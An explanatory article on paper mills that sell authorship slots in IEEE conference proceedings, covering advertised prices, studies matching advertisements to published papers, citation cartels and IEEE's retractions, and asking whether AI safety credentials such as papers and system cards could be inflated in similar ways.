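# Paper mills in conference proceedings as a model for inflated AI safety credentials

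## What paper mills sell and what counts as a safety credential

Paper mills produce or broker research manuscripts and sell places in their author lists. Since 2021 many mills have sold places in conference proceedings, the published collections of papers accepted by a conference. One seller on Facebook asked roughly $64 for the fifth place in the author list of a conference paper about using online technology to manage soil fertility, and $87 for the first. The seller made similar offers for papers on traffic management and industrial automation. All these offers were for conferences of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), one of the largest engineering societies. 李 (2026) described the soil fertility offer in a Chinese science newspaper article, *数百条通过广告购买的论文最终刊发*, which drew on Brainard's *Hundreds of Paper-Mill Papers Peddled in Ads Were Later Published* (2026)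 in *Science*.

Such offers often lead to real publications. *Opening Pandora's box* (Abalkina, Kunešová and colleagues, 2026) matched advertised titles to papers in IEEE proceedings, and the list of matches now has more than 2,000 papers. IEEE has since retracted (formally withdrawn) most of them, including 1,417 in a single batch in October 2026 (王, 2026, *创纪录的撤稿*).

AI companies also depend on documents that outsiders take on trust, such as safety reports and research papers, and people build careers on credits in AI safety research. It is an open question whether anyone could inflate these credentials the way a paper mill's customers inflate their publication records.

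### What the mills sell, and to whom

Definitions of a paper mill differ slightly on what it sells. Anna Abalkina, the social scientist at the Free University of Berlin who led the IEEE study, has described mills as companies that write fraudulent manuscripts on demand and sell co-authorship. According to her analysis, excerpted in infoDOCKET's *Authorship for sale* (2025), one Russian mill made $6.5 million from places it offered between 2019 and 2021. *Systematic manipulation of the publishing process via 'paper mills'* (2020), a discussion document from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises publishers, says that mills may also handle the submission and sell authorship once a journal has accepted the paper. A buyer who comes in at that stage runs no risk of rejection and need not have read the manuscript. The buyer pays for an authorship slot, which is one numbered place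 in the author list.

Yagmur Ozturk, another of the study's authors, described the trade in an interview, *« Si les éditeurs ne font rien, ils seront bientôt débordés »* (Berroir, 2026). Some mills run websites that work like holiday-rental sites, where the customer picks a conference date and gets a list of papers for sale. Others recruit by email or at promotional seminars in universities. They give discounts on bundles of papers, send new-year greetings and answer messages at all hours. Mills also sell citations and help with visa applications. Daily Baltic's *Paper mills offered research paper authorship for up to $800* (2026) reports that journalists at Novaator, the science desk of the Estonian public broadcaster, wrote to seven sellers on WhatsApp and received offers within half an hour.

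The demand comes largely from rules that count publications. Many Indian students must publish in order to graduate, and many academic staff must publish to win promotion. Ozturk told Berroir that 22% of the papers her team identified had co-authors at a single Indian university, one that requires publications for a doctorate. In some countries jobs and research funding depend directly on the number of papers. Universities feel the pressure too, since accrediting bodies look at their output and ranking databases add it up. (India's prominence in the study is partly a product of the search, which covered advertisements in English. Ozturk expects that a search of the social networks popular in China would have given somewhat different results.)

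Paper mills sell more than papers. Retraction Watch's *Buying a first author slot can cost you anywhere from $56* lists advertisements for textbook authorship, patents, design registrations and national awards. Patents are advertised because Indian universities count them towards promotion and tenure. "Anything that could be counted toward a reputation is for sale," one researcher told the site. If that is right, a paper's subject hardly matters to buyers or sellers, and authorship of an AI safety paper would become worth buying as soon as employers or funders began to count it.

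### How a conference paper gets published

Computer science gives conference papers more weight than most sciences, which treat them as a preliminary step to a journal article. In 1999 the Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments, advised universities in a memo that conference publication was "both rigorous and prestigious" and that judging a computer scientist by journal articles alone would miss important work. *Learning to Drive on the Wrong Side of the Road* (Bouma-Sims, 2021), a history of conference publishing in computing, traces the memo to a 1994 National Research Council report. Most of the experimental computer scientists surveyed for that report preferred conferences, mainly because they were faster. Conferences had kept the field's small early community in touch, and as the field grew, their proceedings offered page space that journals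 could not. By 2021 about 2.5 million of the 4.9 million records in dblp, the main bibliography of computer science, were conference papers.

The prestige in that memo belongs to selective conferences with demanding reviewers. A university that simply counts indexed publications gives the same credit for a paper at a small local meeting, and the mills can supply that kind of paper. At an IEEE conference the path from submission to database runs roughly as follows:

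1. A conference committee calls for papers. Its technical programme chair screens them for plagiarism and finds the reviewers. Barr (2025), in *Plagiarism Screening, Machine-generated papers, AI Papers & Reviews, Tortured Phrases/Papers*, a talk to organisers by the head of IEEE's conferences committee, recommends three reviews for each paper and no fewer than two.
2. The author presents the paper in person, which IEEE's *Peer Review Policies for the Author* makes a condition of publication.
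3. The committee sends the accepted papers to IEEE, which checks the finished proceedings for scope and quality. According to IEEE, its integrity committee accepts or rejects the proceedings as a whole and does not rule on single papers.
4. IEEE publishes the proceedings in Xplore, its digital library, and makes them available to indexing services such as Scopus and Web of Science. Those services make their own decisions, so organisers may not promise that a paper will appear in an index, as IEEE's *Getting Started Technical Cosponsorship Toolkit* (2014) warned.

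The weak point is the separation between the first step and the third. A local university or society often runs the conference, and IEEE lends its name as a technical sponsor. Ozturk explained that in this arrangement IEEE takes no direct part in submission, review or revision and receives only the print-ready versions. IEEE has the right to inspect the local review, but 李 reported that it usually does so only after a problem appears. An editor can tell from the final file whether the text makes sense, but not whether two experts read an earlier draft or whether an author was added after acceptance.

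Plagiarism software compares a manuscript with earlier texts, so a ghostwriter's new text can pass. Barr told organisers that paper mills were "very hard to detect, probably more common than we realize". He calculated that if one or two in every thousand of the about 300,000 presentations at IEEE conferences each year were bad papers, several hundred would enter the IEEE Xplore library annually. IEEE now requires any conference that wants its papers in Xplore to provide access to its peer review data. At many smaller events, this should let the publisher see for the first time how papers were reviewed.

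Local control can also corrupt peer review. In Retraction Watch's *Plague of anomalies in conference proceedings hint at systemic issues* (2023), an anonymous researcher said he submitted a paper to an IEEE-sponsored conference at his own university and learned that two colleagues would review it. When he reported the conflict of interest, the chair replied that recruiting reviewers from the host institution was standard procedure, although most of the papers also came from there. This is one person's account of one conference, and he added that many IEEE conferences have independent reviewers and accept only 30% of submissions. Still, the practice is common enough that Barr devoted a slide to it, telling organisers to watch the share of papers and reviewers from the host institution.

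Citation cartels often operate alongside the sale of papers. Members of a cartel cite one another, or sell citations, to raise their citation counts. Higher counts make them look more influential, and employers and ranking databases measure influence separately from the number of papers.

A collusion ring is a group of researchers who agree to review one another's papers favourably. Its members may have written every word of their papers, but they get them accepted by fraud.

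### Safety credentials at AI companies

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a model, they run safety evaluations, which test whether the model has dangerous abilities or tendencies, or whether its safeguards work. A tester might measure how much the model helps an untrained person with the steps towards a biological weapon, or spend a week trying to get it to answer requests it is meant to refuse. The company then publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. It may also write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

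Outside evaluators do some of the testing. These are organisations other than the developer that test a model or check the developer's safety claims, such as METR, Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute. Company researchers also publish ordinary scientific papers on safety, many of them at the large computing conferences.

All of these can serve as safety credentials, meaning anything that earns a person or company trust on AI safety. A hospital or bank choosing a model uses them to judge whether the model will leak records or follow a stranger's instructions. Regulators use the companies' own tests as evidence, and the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. Job applicants who care about safety look at a company's record before joining, and the company's recruiters look at the applicants' papers.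 Investors and charitable foundations consider both records and papers. Few of these people could repeat a test themselves, because the full experiment may need the company's internal access to the model and weeks of specialist time.

Safety credentials resemble conference papers mainly in that readers rely on a document without having seen how it was made. A large difference is that a conference paper's author, reviewers and publisher usually work for different organisations, whereas a company that issues a system card designs most of the tests, writes the report and publishes it. The company does not need to deceive a programme chair or get the report indexed. An outside evaluator adds another check, but works with whatever access and time the company grants.

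### Who might inflate a safety credential

"Gaming" can mean different acts depending on who does it, and the comparison with paper mills fits some of them much better than others.

Job seekers most closely resemble a paper mill's ordinary customers. Applicants for AI safety jobs need evidence of ability, usually a paper with their name on it. If recruiters count papers without asking what the applicant did, an authorship slot is worth money, and an outside business could sell one without any AI company knowing. A careful recruiter can expose a purchased authorship with an hour's technical interview, so the risk is greatest when recruiters use publication lists to screen many candidates before interviewing them.

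Teams inside a company would probably trade in something other than money, since they compete for staff, computing power and influence over when a model ships. A manager might add a senior colleague to an author list in return for support, or leave a contractor off it. A team that both builds and tests a safeguard has a reason to choose the easier test. The closest conference example is the host university in the anonymous researcher's account, where colleagues approved one another's work without anyone having to pay for a slot, and the whole department gained.

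The company itself has even less use for a mill, because it employs capable researchers and can put its own name on as many papers as it likes. It might, however, want its models to look better than the evidence supports, to help it gain sales, recruits or lighter regulation. It could do this through selective reporting, which means publishing favourable results and leaving out the others, without stating anything false. It could also use safetywashing, which means presenting work as a safety advance when it does little to reduce risk. Neither requires a false author or a fake experiment, so the methods used to catch paper mills, such as matching titles to advertisements, would not detect either one.

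The paper-mill comparison is a hypothesis, and it may hold for job applicants but not for companies. No sale of authorship inside a frontier AI company is publicly known, but this is weak evidence against private deals. Anton Sokolov, a doctoral student at Tallinn University of Technology, compiled nearly 15,000 retraction records, mostly from computer science, and found that direct authorship misconduct accounted for less than 2% of them. Sales of authorship are more common than this figure suggests. Daily Baltic's *Paper mills may influence what AI systems tell users* (2026) explained that publishers can document only what they can prove, and that buyers and sellers usually make their deals in private conversations that leave no clear trace in the paper.

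The silence is somewhat better evidence against an open market. Mills advertise because they need to reach strangers, and Abalkina and colleagues found the mills' papers through those advertisements, even though sellers delete many of them within weeks or months. Anyone selling slots on AI company papers to the public would have to advertise too. A manager who trades a place in an author list for a favour would not need to, and neither would a company that leaves a bad result out of a system card.

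## What the advertisements show, and which papers were published

Advertisements are the most direct evidence of the trade in authorship. In *BuyTheBy*, Richardson, Hong and Abalkina (2026) collected 18,710 advertisements that seven businesses posted between March 2020 and April 2026. The businesses appear to operate from India, Iraq, Uzbekistan, Latvia, Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan. The researchers recorded what sellers asked for but did not check whether the papers were published. Abalkina, Marie Kunešová, Yagmur Ozturk and Solal Pirelli examined that question in the study of IEEE conferences.

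### What an authorship slot costs

Three of the seven businesses advertise in public channels on the messaging app Telegram, and the researchers saved those channels with the app's export function. The Indian seller switched the function off soon afterwards. The other four list their papers on websites, which the researchers archived, in some cases on several dates. They extracted the prices, partly with software and partly by hand, and converted them to dollars. Sellers often repeat an advertisement, so the 51,812 prices in the dataset cover only 20,598 different positions, most of them places in author lists. For the figures below, Richardson and colleagues counted each place on an academic article once, at its latest price.

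| Place in the author list | Places with a price | Median price | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4,206 | $788 | $57 | $5,631 |
| Second | 4,376 | $676 | $54 | $5,068 |
| Third | 4,397 | $570 | $48 | $4,505 |
| Fourth | 2,995 | $560 | $42 | $3,379 |
| Fifth | 1,618 | $420 | $36 | $1,800 |
| Sixth | 154 | $463 | $48 | $1,550 |

The sixth author position probably looks more expensive than the fifth because few papers had a sixth position for sale, and those papers came from a different mix of sellers.

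The median price of $788 for a first place is a poor guide to any one market. The Russian business posted 12,915 of the advertisements, more than two thirds, and generally asked the highest prices. Retraction Watch reported that the Indian business charged less than $150 for every slot. Richardson attributes the gap to income differences between the countries where the mills operate. He and his co-authors chose sellers partly for convenience, looking for public channels with plenty of text and prices and leaving out image and video advertisements. The dataset contains no sellers from Iran or China, both large markets. For China, they cite a 2013 investigation in *Science*, in which one firm asked between $1,600 and $26,300 for a place on a paper.

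Four of the seven businesses never name the journal in which a paper will appear, but they tell buyers which databases index it and roughly how it ranks. Sellers mentioned Scopus in 12,012 of the advertisements and Web of Science in 5,136. One Russian contract offered the third author position on an article about boron nitride nanosheets for 41,000 roubles, roughly $560 at the time. The seller guaranteed that the databases would index the article, and the contract counted the service as complete once a journal confirmed acceptance. The customer signs without knowing which journal that will be. Guaranteed indexing suits someone whose university counts Scopus records, but it would be worth much less to an applicant for an AI safety job, whose prospective employer is more likely to look for particular conferences or to read the paper.

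The Indian business had the most varied list, with thirteen types of product, from patents to a "national" award. It posted more advertisements for textbook authorship (234) than for articles (99). It advertised British design registrations, which protect only the look of a product, as "UK design patents". The usual price of first authorship on a textbook fell from about $180 to about $84 in the second half of 2022.

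The Russian business learned that researchers were watching its website and added 17,763 fake contracts, more than twice the number of real ones. It based their titles on articles other people had already published. Anyone who matched those titles to the literature would have accused thousands of authors who had never dealt with a mill. Richardson and colleagues could identify the fakes because each listed a price of zero and had no working purchase button. The seller could have made the fakes much harder to spot with slightly more effort. Every study that relies on advertisements has to allow for the possibility that sellers have planted false ones to mislead investigators.

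All the figures so far are asking prices, and an advertisement may be old or false. Estonian journalists wrote to sellers on WhatsApp, and Peetsalu (2026), in *Experiment*, described how easily a researcher can buy authorship this way. The reporters found the sellers in Facebook groups with harmless names such as "Free Scopus publication and research help", where AI-generated posters advertised what looked like consulting. According to Daily Baltic, one seller asked $800, close to the median for a first-author place in *BuyTheBy*. The enquiries show that sellers answer and quote a price, but a quick offer does not prove that the paper will appear.

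Sellers also approach researchers who have shown no interest. In August 2026 the computer scientist Richard Fateman received an email offering him co-authorship of articles intended for prestigious journals. The sender, a company called Springer Journals Online, has no connection with the publisher Springer, as Retraction Watch's *A company named Springer that isn’t the publisher is offering authorship* (2026) explained.

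### From advertised titles to published papers

Abalkina and colleagues began by searching social media as a customer would. Kunešová, a researcher at the University of West Bohemia, said in INFO.zcu's *Unscrupulous practices of paper mills* that they spent several months searching Facebook, LinkedIn and Instagram for phrases about author positions. They also followed WhatsApp and Telegram groups and used advertisements that Nick Wise, a research integrity manager at the publisher Taylor & Francis, had been collecting. They found more than 200 channels with a combined audience of over 600,000, according to Ozturk, though that total counts some people more than once.

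A typical offer gives the paper's title, the authorship places for sale and the price of each. The researchers found 4,407 different titles in offers for conference papers posted between 2021 and 2025. They used software to search for these titles in IEEE's published proceedings, and people checked the results. A paper counted if its title matched an advertised one exactly or almost exactly.

They found 2,062 such papers in 366 volumes of proceedings. These figures come from a revised version of the study. The first version, from April 2026, had 1,720 papers in 286 volumes, and those numbers still appear in some accounts. Ozturk told Berroir that the team had expected to find about a hundred offers, half of them leading to a publication. They found more than forty times as many offers, 47% of which led to a publication.

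Some papers in the remaining 53% may not have sold, or reviewers may have rejected them. Others probably came out under a different title, since mills are known to change titles to protect their clients, or with another publisher. The April version included 139 similar papers in proceedings from Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and others. The team also missed any advertisement that a seller deleted before the team reached it. The count of 2,062 is therefore a minimum, and Kunešová called it the tip of the iceberg.

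Abalkina had used the same approach before, in her study of the Russian mill International Publisher. She compared 1,009 offers from 2019 to 2021 with the published literature and linked at least 436 papers to them, or 43%. COPE, which described an early version of that study with 434 papers, reported that the authorship slots on offer were worth $6.5 million, so the firm earned less if some went unsold.

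The two studies found similar proportions in quite different markets, which suggests that a large share of advertised papers does get published. International Publisher's papers would have been harder to notice than the IEEE ones. It tailored each manuscript and spread its papers over 154 journals, according to a summary for the Peer Review Congress. That is about three papers per journal, and an editor who sees one or two of them has little to compare. The IEEE papers averaged between five and six per volume, and all went to a single publisher, which could have compared its conferences.

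The matching papers were unevenly distributed across conferences. At the worst-affected conference, 23.51% of the papers matched an advertisement. 李 reported that the share exceeded 10% at conferences with at least 25 matching papers, and 20% at three of them. In an earlier study, *Year after year*, Swart and Cabanac (2024) found similar clusters by searching proceedings for "tortured phrases", the odd synonyms that appear when software rewords a copied text. At one IEEE conference in 2022, 44 papers, or 17% of the proceedings, contained at least five such phrases. The problem recurred in more than one year in 172 conference series. The more likely explanation is that some organisers review very little and that mills have learned which ones, since a single careless reviewer could not produce this pattern.

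Selective conferences seem much safer. IEEE also runs some of these, but a press release on the April version described the affected conferences as lower-prestige, according to For Better Science's *Schneider Shorts of 1 May 2026* (2026). Kunešová is "not at all worried" that mills will get into the very best conferences on a large scale, because competition there is fierce and mills prefer places where acceptance is likely. She is concerned that growing numbers of submissions to leading conferences leave reviewers less time for each paper. Researchers at AI companies publish much of their safety work at selective conferences, so the IEEE results are weak evidence about those companies' papers and more relevant to judging an unknown applicant with a long list of papers from small conferences.

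### Six authors who had never worked together

Titles can match by coincidence, especially when they are strings of common technical terms. The team therefore checked whether the matched papers were unusual in other ways, and found that they were.

The clearest sign was the number of authors. The matched papers had six authors far more often than expected by chance, and at some IEEE conferences up to 73% of all papers listed exactly six. Research groups vary in size, so it is hard to think of an ordinary reason for this pattern. Abalkina suspects that the layout of IEEE's web pages discourages buyers from paying for a seventh place. The advertisements partly support her suspicion, since in June 2024 the Indian seller in *BuyTheBy* told customers that it allowed "Only 6 Authors Per Title".

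The 2,062 papers listed more than 7,500 researchers from 56 countries as authors. Ozturk said that the researchers on each paper all came from different institutions or countries and had never worked together on anything else, which is rare in normal research. One would expect this pattern if strangers had answered the same advertisement. She also described generic content, examples that did not fit the subject and graphs that conveyed nothing. Many of the papers showed signs of citation manipulation.

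None of these signs is enough to show that a particular paper came from a paper mill. Six scientists from six universities may well write one paper together and never collaborate again. But so many coincidences across two thousand papers are very unlikely, so the evidence is much stronger for the group as a whole than for any one paper.

About 93% of the papers had at least one co-author in India. Of the 109 conferences that published five or more matching papers, 95 took place there, according to 王. Publication rules are the main cause, but searching in English also raised the figure, and the focus on IEEE probably raised it further. In *BuyTheBy*, the seller that specialised in IEEE conferences was Indian, while the sellers in Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan mostly offered journal articles and often advertised in other languages. The 93% therefore describes customers of English-language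 sellers of IEEE papers, not paper-mill customers worldwide.

### The share of IEEE's output, and the income from one paper

IEEE conferences publish roughly 300,000 papers a year. The 2,062 matched papers appeared between 2021 and 2026, which makes about 344 a year:

344 ÷ 300,000 ≈ 0.11%, or about one paper in 870.

With IEEE's latest figure of 350,000 papers a year, the share falls to about 0.10%. It was probably higher in the early years, because IEEE published fewer papers then. (A reader's comment under a Retraction Watch article cites a tax filing's figure of 208,000 for 2021.) Barr, the head of IEEE's conferences committee, had guessed that one or two papers in every thousand were bad. The matched papers alone reach the bottom of that range, and they exclude papers that mills advertised in other languages, sold privately or published under a new title, so his guess was more likely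 too low than too high.

IEEE sponsors more than 2,000 conferences a year, so the 366 affected volumes represent about 3% of its conferences over six years. Most organisers have probably never accepted an advertised paper.

The income from one paper is harder to work out, because sellers rarely list all six places at once. In the June 2024 advertisement the Indian seller asked 8,000 rupees for a second place, 7,000 for a third, 6,000 for a fourth and 5,000 for a fifth. If the same steps continue in both directions, a first place costs 9,000 rupees and a sixth 4,000. All six then bring in:

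9,000 + 8,000 + 7,000 + 6,000 + 5,000 + 4,000 = 39,000 rupees, or about $470.

The soil fertility paper advertised on Facebook, at $87 for the first place and $64 for the fifth, gives a similar total of about $436. Across the IEEE study, first places cost between $43 and $400 and last places between $11 and $200. If prices fell in even steps from first to last, a paper would bring in about $160 to $1,800.

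At $470 each, all 2,062 papers would have earned the mills just under $1 million over six years, split among many sellers. International Publisher's slots were worth about $6,400 per paper, if the $6.5 million covers the same 1,009 offers. A mill that earns $470 from a paper cannot pay a competent scientist to write it and also cover a conference fee, but it can afford to copy or generate the text. Brian Perron, who teaches social work at the University of Michigan and has published on paper mills, told Retraction Watch that mills are probably using AI to write the papers while still managing the publication process themselves.

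All four titles in the June 2024 advertisement concerned machine learning or AI, including one on identifying students' interests with deep learning. The seller could add a title on AI safety to such a list without changing anything else about the business. Applicants in richer countries would find the price trivial, and the main drawback for them would be the risk of discovery. Whether they would benefit from buying depends on how employers reward publications.

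### How IEEE responded

IEEE had received warnings before. In June 2023 Retraction Watch reported that IEEE was still selling hundreds of suspicious conference papers on its website, including a nonsensical one on lung-cancer detection for $33. Ozturk's team sent its study to IEEE's head of publication ethics before posting it in April 2026, and Ozturk found the organisation receptive. In May 2026 Amanda Sulicz, who manages research integrity at IEEE, told a world conference on the subject that IEEE was considering changes to some of its conference policies.

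By mid-August IEEE had retracted 66 of the 2,062 papers. The study may have had little to do with these retractions, since Ozturk said in September that IEEE had not yet retracted any of the papers in response to it and that some of them had been withdrawn earlier. But Luigi Longobardi, IEEE's director of publishing ethics and conduct, said that IEEE had retracted 1,700 conference papers in 2025 and another 1,200 in the first part of 2026. He added that IEEE might run its screening software on more conference submissions and more carefully check the local partners that organise conferences.

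In late October, IEEE retracted a batch of 1,417 papers. This raised the total to 1,622, or 79% of the researchers' list, and left 440 papers unretracted. Specialists in research integrity described it as the largest single batch that any academic publisher had retracted. Abalkina said, in effect, that the speed was unbelievable. She had posted the study six months earlier and had publicly urged IEEE to hurry two months earlier.

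IEEE said that it had used new technology and advanced screening to review the papers. It also stressed that they made up less than 0.06% of its conference publications over six years, as Research Information's *IEEE retracts approximately 1,400 papers following integrity review* reported. The percentage implies a total of nearly 2.4 million papers, or almost 400,000 a year, somewhat more than the 350,000 that IEEE gives as its annual output, though the difference hardly matters. The percentage is a poor measure of how many bad papers IEEE has published because it covers only the papers in that batch, all of which came from a list that outsiders had compiled from the advertisements they happened to find.

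The retractions strengthen the study, but they are only partly independent evidence, because IEEE started from the researchers' list and probably wouldn't have looked at most of these papers otherwise. Still, publishers have good reasons not to retract sound work, since doing so angers authors and harms the publisher's reputation, and IEEE agreed with the researchers about nearly four in five papers. IEEE may have cleared the other 440 or not yet decided on them.

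### Which authors paid

A matching title connects a paper with an advertisement, but it does not show that any particular author paid. IEEE was similarly cautious in its retraction notices, writing that authorship of the papers may have been sold.

It is hard to say more because some places have often gone by the time a seller posts an advertisement. The paper on students' interests had only its third place left, and nothing in the advertisement indicates who held the others. In March 2024 the Iraqi seller advertised a paper on solar energy that had already been through revision for *Energy Systems*, a Springer Nature journal. The seller asked between $350 and $600 for a place, marked the fifth place as booked and did not offer the first. That September the journal published a paper with exactly the same title. The first place could have belonged to the ghostwriter, an earlier customer, or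 a researcher who had done real work and let a broker sell the rest of the author list.

Some co-authors may not have known that authorship was for sale. A researcher could contribute honestly to a paper while a colleague sold the remaining places. A mill could add a respected name without permission to make the author list more convincing. It could also copy the title of a genuine manuscript into an advertisement, much as the Russian business did with its decoys. Nobody has counted how often any of this happens, and a search of titles cannot show it.

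Perron suggested judging such cases on the "preponderance of evidence", meaning that the link between advertisement and paper is more likely than not. An advertisement is much stronger evidence if it appeared before the paper than after it, and a matching abstract also strengthens the link. Tim Kersjes, the head of research integrity at Springer Nature, warned against relying on any single signal and noted that publishers intercept some advertised papers before publication. A preponderance of evidence may be enough to retract a paper, because a retraction corrects the record and need not assign blame, but it is a weak basis for ending someone's career.

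Abalkina and her co-authors did not name the matched papers' authors in their article, but they published a dataset that identifies each paper. For Better Science, a blog on research misconduct, used the dataset to find the most frequent authors and listed them by name. The blog treats authorship as proof of guilt. The data cannot support that for any individual, although someone who appears on thirty advertised papers has more to explain than someone who appears on one.

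Longobardi asked the employers and funders of the listed researchers to help investigate who really wrote the papers. Employers and funders can do this better than a publisher because they can ask for drafts, data and correspondence. An AI company that found an applicant's name in the dataset could investigate in a similar way, starting by asking the applicant to explain the experiment.

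## Citation cartels and other traces in the published record

Universities and ranking databases count citations as well as papers, so someone who buys a place in an author list may want to buy citations too. Both purchases can leave traces in the published record, which investigators can search without seeing an advertisement.

### How a broker sells citations

An anonymous participant explained the trade in citations on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss problems in published papers. Smut Clyde, a pseudonymous blogger who investigates paper mills, quoted the account on For Better Science. A client pays an agent, who adds the client's papers to a pool. When the client has a new manuscript, the agent uses its title and keywords to list papers from the pool to cite. Other clients later cite the first client's papers in the same way. The agent promises a certain number of citations, for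 example 30 in the next year.

Suppose five clients each have one paper in the pool, and each paper has two honest citations. Each client then writes a new manuscript that cites two of the other clients' papers, as the broker instructs.

| Client | Cites papers by | Receives citations from | Citations before | Citations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B and C | D and E | 2 | 4 |
| B | C and D | E and A | 2 | 4 |
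| C | D and E | A and B | 2 | 4 |
| D | E and A | B and C | 2 | 4 |
| E | A and B | C and D | 2 | 4 |

Every client's citation count has doubled without the reciprocal citations that a simple cartel would produce. An analyst might still notice that a citation links every possible pair of clients. In a pool of 500 clients, the same rule would produce 1,000 citations among 124,750 possible pairs. Fewer than 1% of the pairs would be linked, so the group would not look dense.

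Smut Clyde has listed more than 3,000 papers that gave suspicious citations and nearly 2,000 that received them, and only a minority of participants in these citation pools appear on both lists. Some clients probably pay money instead of returning citations. Paper mills can also add citations to the manuscripts they sell, as the computer scientist Cyril Labbé pointed out in a news report reproduced by NYU. Someone who buys a finished paper has little reason to care what it cites.

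Irrelevant references are therefore a better clue than mutual citation. Smut Clyde found two papers on perovskites, a class of crystals, that both cited an article about light in "panda-patterned" nanocircuits. Other bought citations never appear in the paper. *How thousands of invisible citations sneak into papers* (Retraction Watch, 2023) describes references that existed only in the metadata, the file a publisher sends to citation databases. A publisher can resubmit that file any time after publication. An investigator can detect the additions by comparing the file with the printed reference list.

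Preprints, which authors post online before peer review, make this even easier. According to The Publication Plan's *Citation manipulation* (2024), a team led by the computer scientist Yasir Zaki investigated the sale of citations undercover and found that sellers relied heavily on fake preprints. Another group listed papers credited to a cat on Google Scholar and raised the cat's citation count with fake papers on ResearchGate.

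### Many citations and few readers

In October 2026, Adrian Barnett, a statistician at Queensland University of Technology (QUT), and his colleagues published a study of citations in cancer research in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The university announced it as *Suspicious citation numbers are a red flag for research paper mill slop* (2026). The team analysed 33,159 articles that 20 high-impact molecular cancer research journals published between 2012 and 2023.

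*Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, published in *The BMJ* in January 2026, describes the tool used to find suspect articles. The researchers trained BERT, a language model, to recognise titles and abstracts resembling those of retracted paper-mill papers. It flagged many papers in which other researchers had found wrong gene sequences or cell lines, although it had no access to those findings. Because the tool uses titles and abstracts, not reference lists, any unusual citations among the flagged articles are additional evidence.

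A screen of 20 journals flagged 4,085 articles, or 12.3%, and only *Nature Cancer* had none. Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026) reports that the flagged articles received 50% to 100% more citations than the others within one to three years of publication, but had fewer readers and fewer online visits. Most of their citations came from other flagged articles. Barnett believes the mills cite their own earlier products, so that customers get citations as part of the deal.

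Two journals stood out. 许悦 (2026), in *论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍*, a Chinese newspaper report on the preprint, wrote that 57% of the citations to *Molecular Cancer* and the *Journal of Experimental & Clinical Cancer Research* came from flagged articles. The researchers estimated that suspect articles raised the second journal's two-year citation rate by 10% to 21% a year. A small calculation shows how this can happen. If a fraction *f* of a journal's articles receives *k* times as many citations as the rest, the journal's average rises by

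*f* × (*k* − 1).

If a fifth of a journal's articles receive 1.5 to 2 times as many citations, the journal's average rises by 10% to 20%. Honest authors in the journal also benefit, since employers often judge a paper by that average.

Adam Day, who founded the research-data company Clear Skies, objected that the tool sometimes flags genuine papers. Barnett accepted that it may have done so here but said that the overall trend would hold in such a large sample. Barnett is probably right, because genuine papers with ordinary citation counts would narrow the difference between the two groups. The objection matters much more for individual authors. If the tool wrongly flagged 5% of, say, 30,000 genuine articles, that would be 1,500 papers, more than a third of all those flagged. QUT (2026) had already stressed in January that the tool's flags were not confirmed fraud and that specialists should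 check them.

A fashionable topic could also explain part of the result, since its researchers write similar abstracts and cite one another. It less easily explains why the articles have fewer readers. BioMed Central, which publishes both journals, is reviewing the findings.

### Garbled phrases in conference proceedings

Conference papers contain cruder traces called tortured phrases, which appear when paraphrasing software replaces standard terms in copied text. Retraction Watch has reported "bosom peril" for breast cancer, "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence and "arbitrary backwoods" for random forest, a common machine learning method.

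Swart and Cabanac counted 3,848 conference papers published between 2008 and 2023 that contained at least five such phrases. IEEE published 3,227 of them, or 84%, partly because it publishes so many conference papers. Those 3,227 are only about one in 700 of its total. But they were also much more concentrated in individual conferences than those of the Association for Computing Machinery, the other main computing society, which had 45 such papers across 35 conferences and no more than four at any one. The IEEE conference with the most was ICERECT 2022, a meeting on electronics and computer science, with 44. Among the 172 series affected in more than one year, ICACCS accumulated 82 papers over six years.

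Tortured phrases are good evidence that someone reworded a text by machine, but they do not show that anyone sold the paper. Some papers with these phrases also have citation problems. Kendra Albert, a clinical instructor at Harvard Law School, examined the nonsensical IEEE paper on lung cancer and found that it cited many works on epilepsy and wrongly summarised much of that research as being about lung cancer. The anonymous researcher who complained about reviewing at his own university added that conference organisers can use such a reviewing system to get their own work cited in submissions. Albert sent IEEE a list of 15 conferences with up to 49 flagged papers each, but warned that not every flagged paper involves misconduct.

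This trace will probably fade. Newer language models can reword a text without producing such phrases, so a low count in recent proceedings would not mean that people have stopped copying.

### Editors who accepted one another's papers

In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) investigated who accepted large clusters of bad papers. They used the journal *PLOS ONE*, which names the editor who handled each article. The journal had published 276,956 articles, accepted by 18,329 editors, and had retracted 702.

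For each editor, the researchers calculated how many retractions to expect by chance, based on the journal's retraction rate in each year. An editor who accepted 100 articles in years when the journal retracted one in 400 would expect a quarter of a retraction. The chance of five or more would be less than one in 100,000. The test identified 22 editors with improbably many retractions. The researchers then added editors whose articles had drawn unusually many PubPeer comments, or who had often sent their own papers to editors already under suspicion, bringing the total to 45.

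These 45 people made up 0.25% of the editors and handled 1.3% of the articles, but 30.2% of the retracted ones. *PLOS ONE* retracted about one in 17 of the articles they accepted, and about one in 560 of everyone else's. Part of this difference arises because the researchers chose many of the editors for their retractions. The links between the editors are more telling. Between 2020 and 2023, one group of editors in four countries sent most of their submissions to one another. The journal has retracted more than half of the articles this group accepted, with nearly identical notices about authorship, competing interests and peer review.

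IEEE's proceedings did not name editors in a usable form, so the researchers treated each of 19,969 conferences as one editor. They identified 84 with too many retractions and 183 with too many papers containing tortured phrases. At least seven conference series had an excess of tortured phrases every year they took place. This supports the suspicion that some organisers keep accepting such papers, but it cannot show whether they are dishonest or careless.

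The team also linked 2,213 articles that shared images. Articles with the same images tended to appear at about the same time and with the same publisher. Richardson (2025) wrote on his blog that mills seem to place papers "wholesale, not custom-made", probably with the knowing help of editors. One Indian broker, the Academic Research and Development Association, listed journals in which it guaranteed publication. Its list grew from 14 journals in 2018 to 86 in 2024, and it replaced journals after Scopus stopped indexing them. One such list included an HIV/AIDS care journal that had published an article about roasting hazelnuts.

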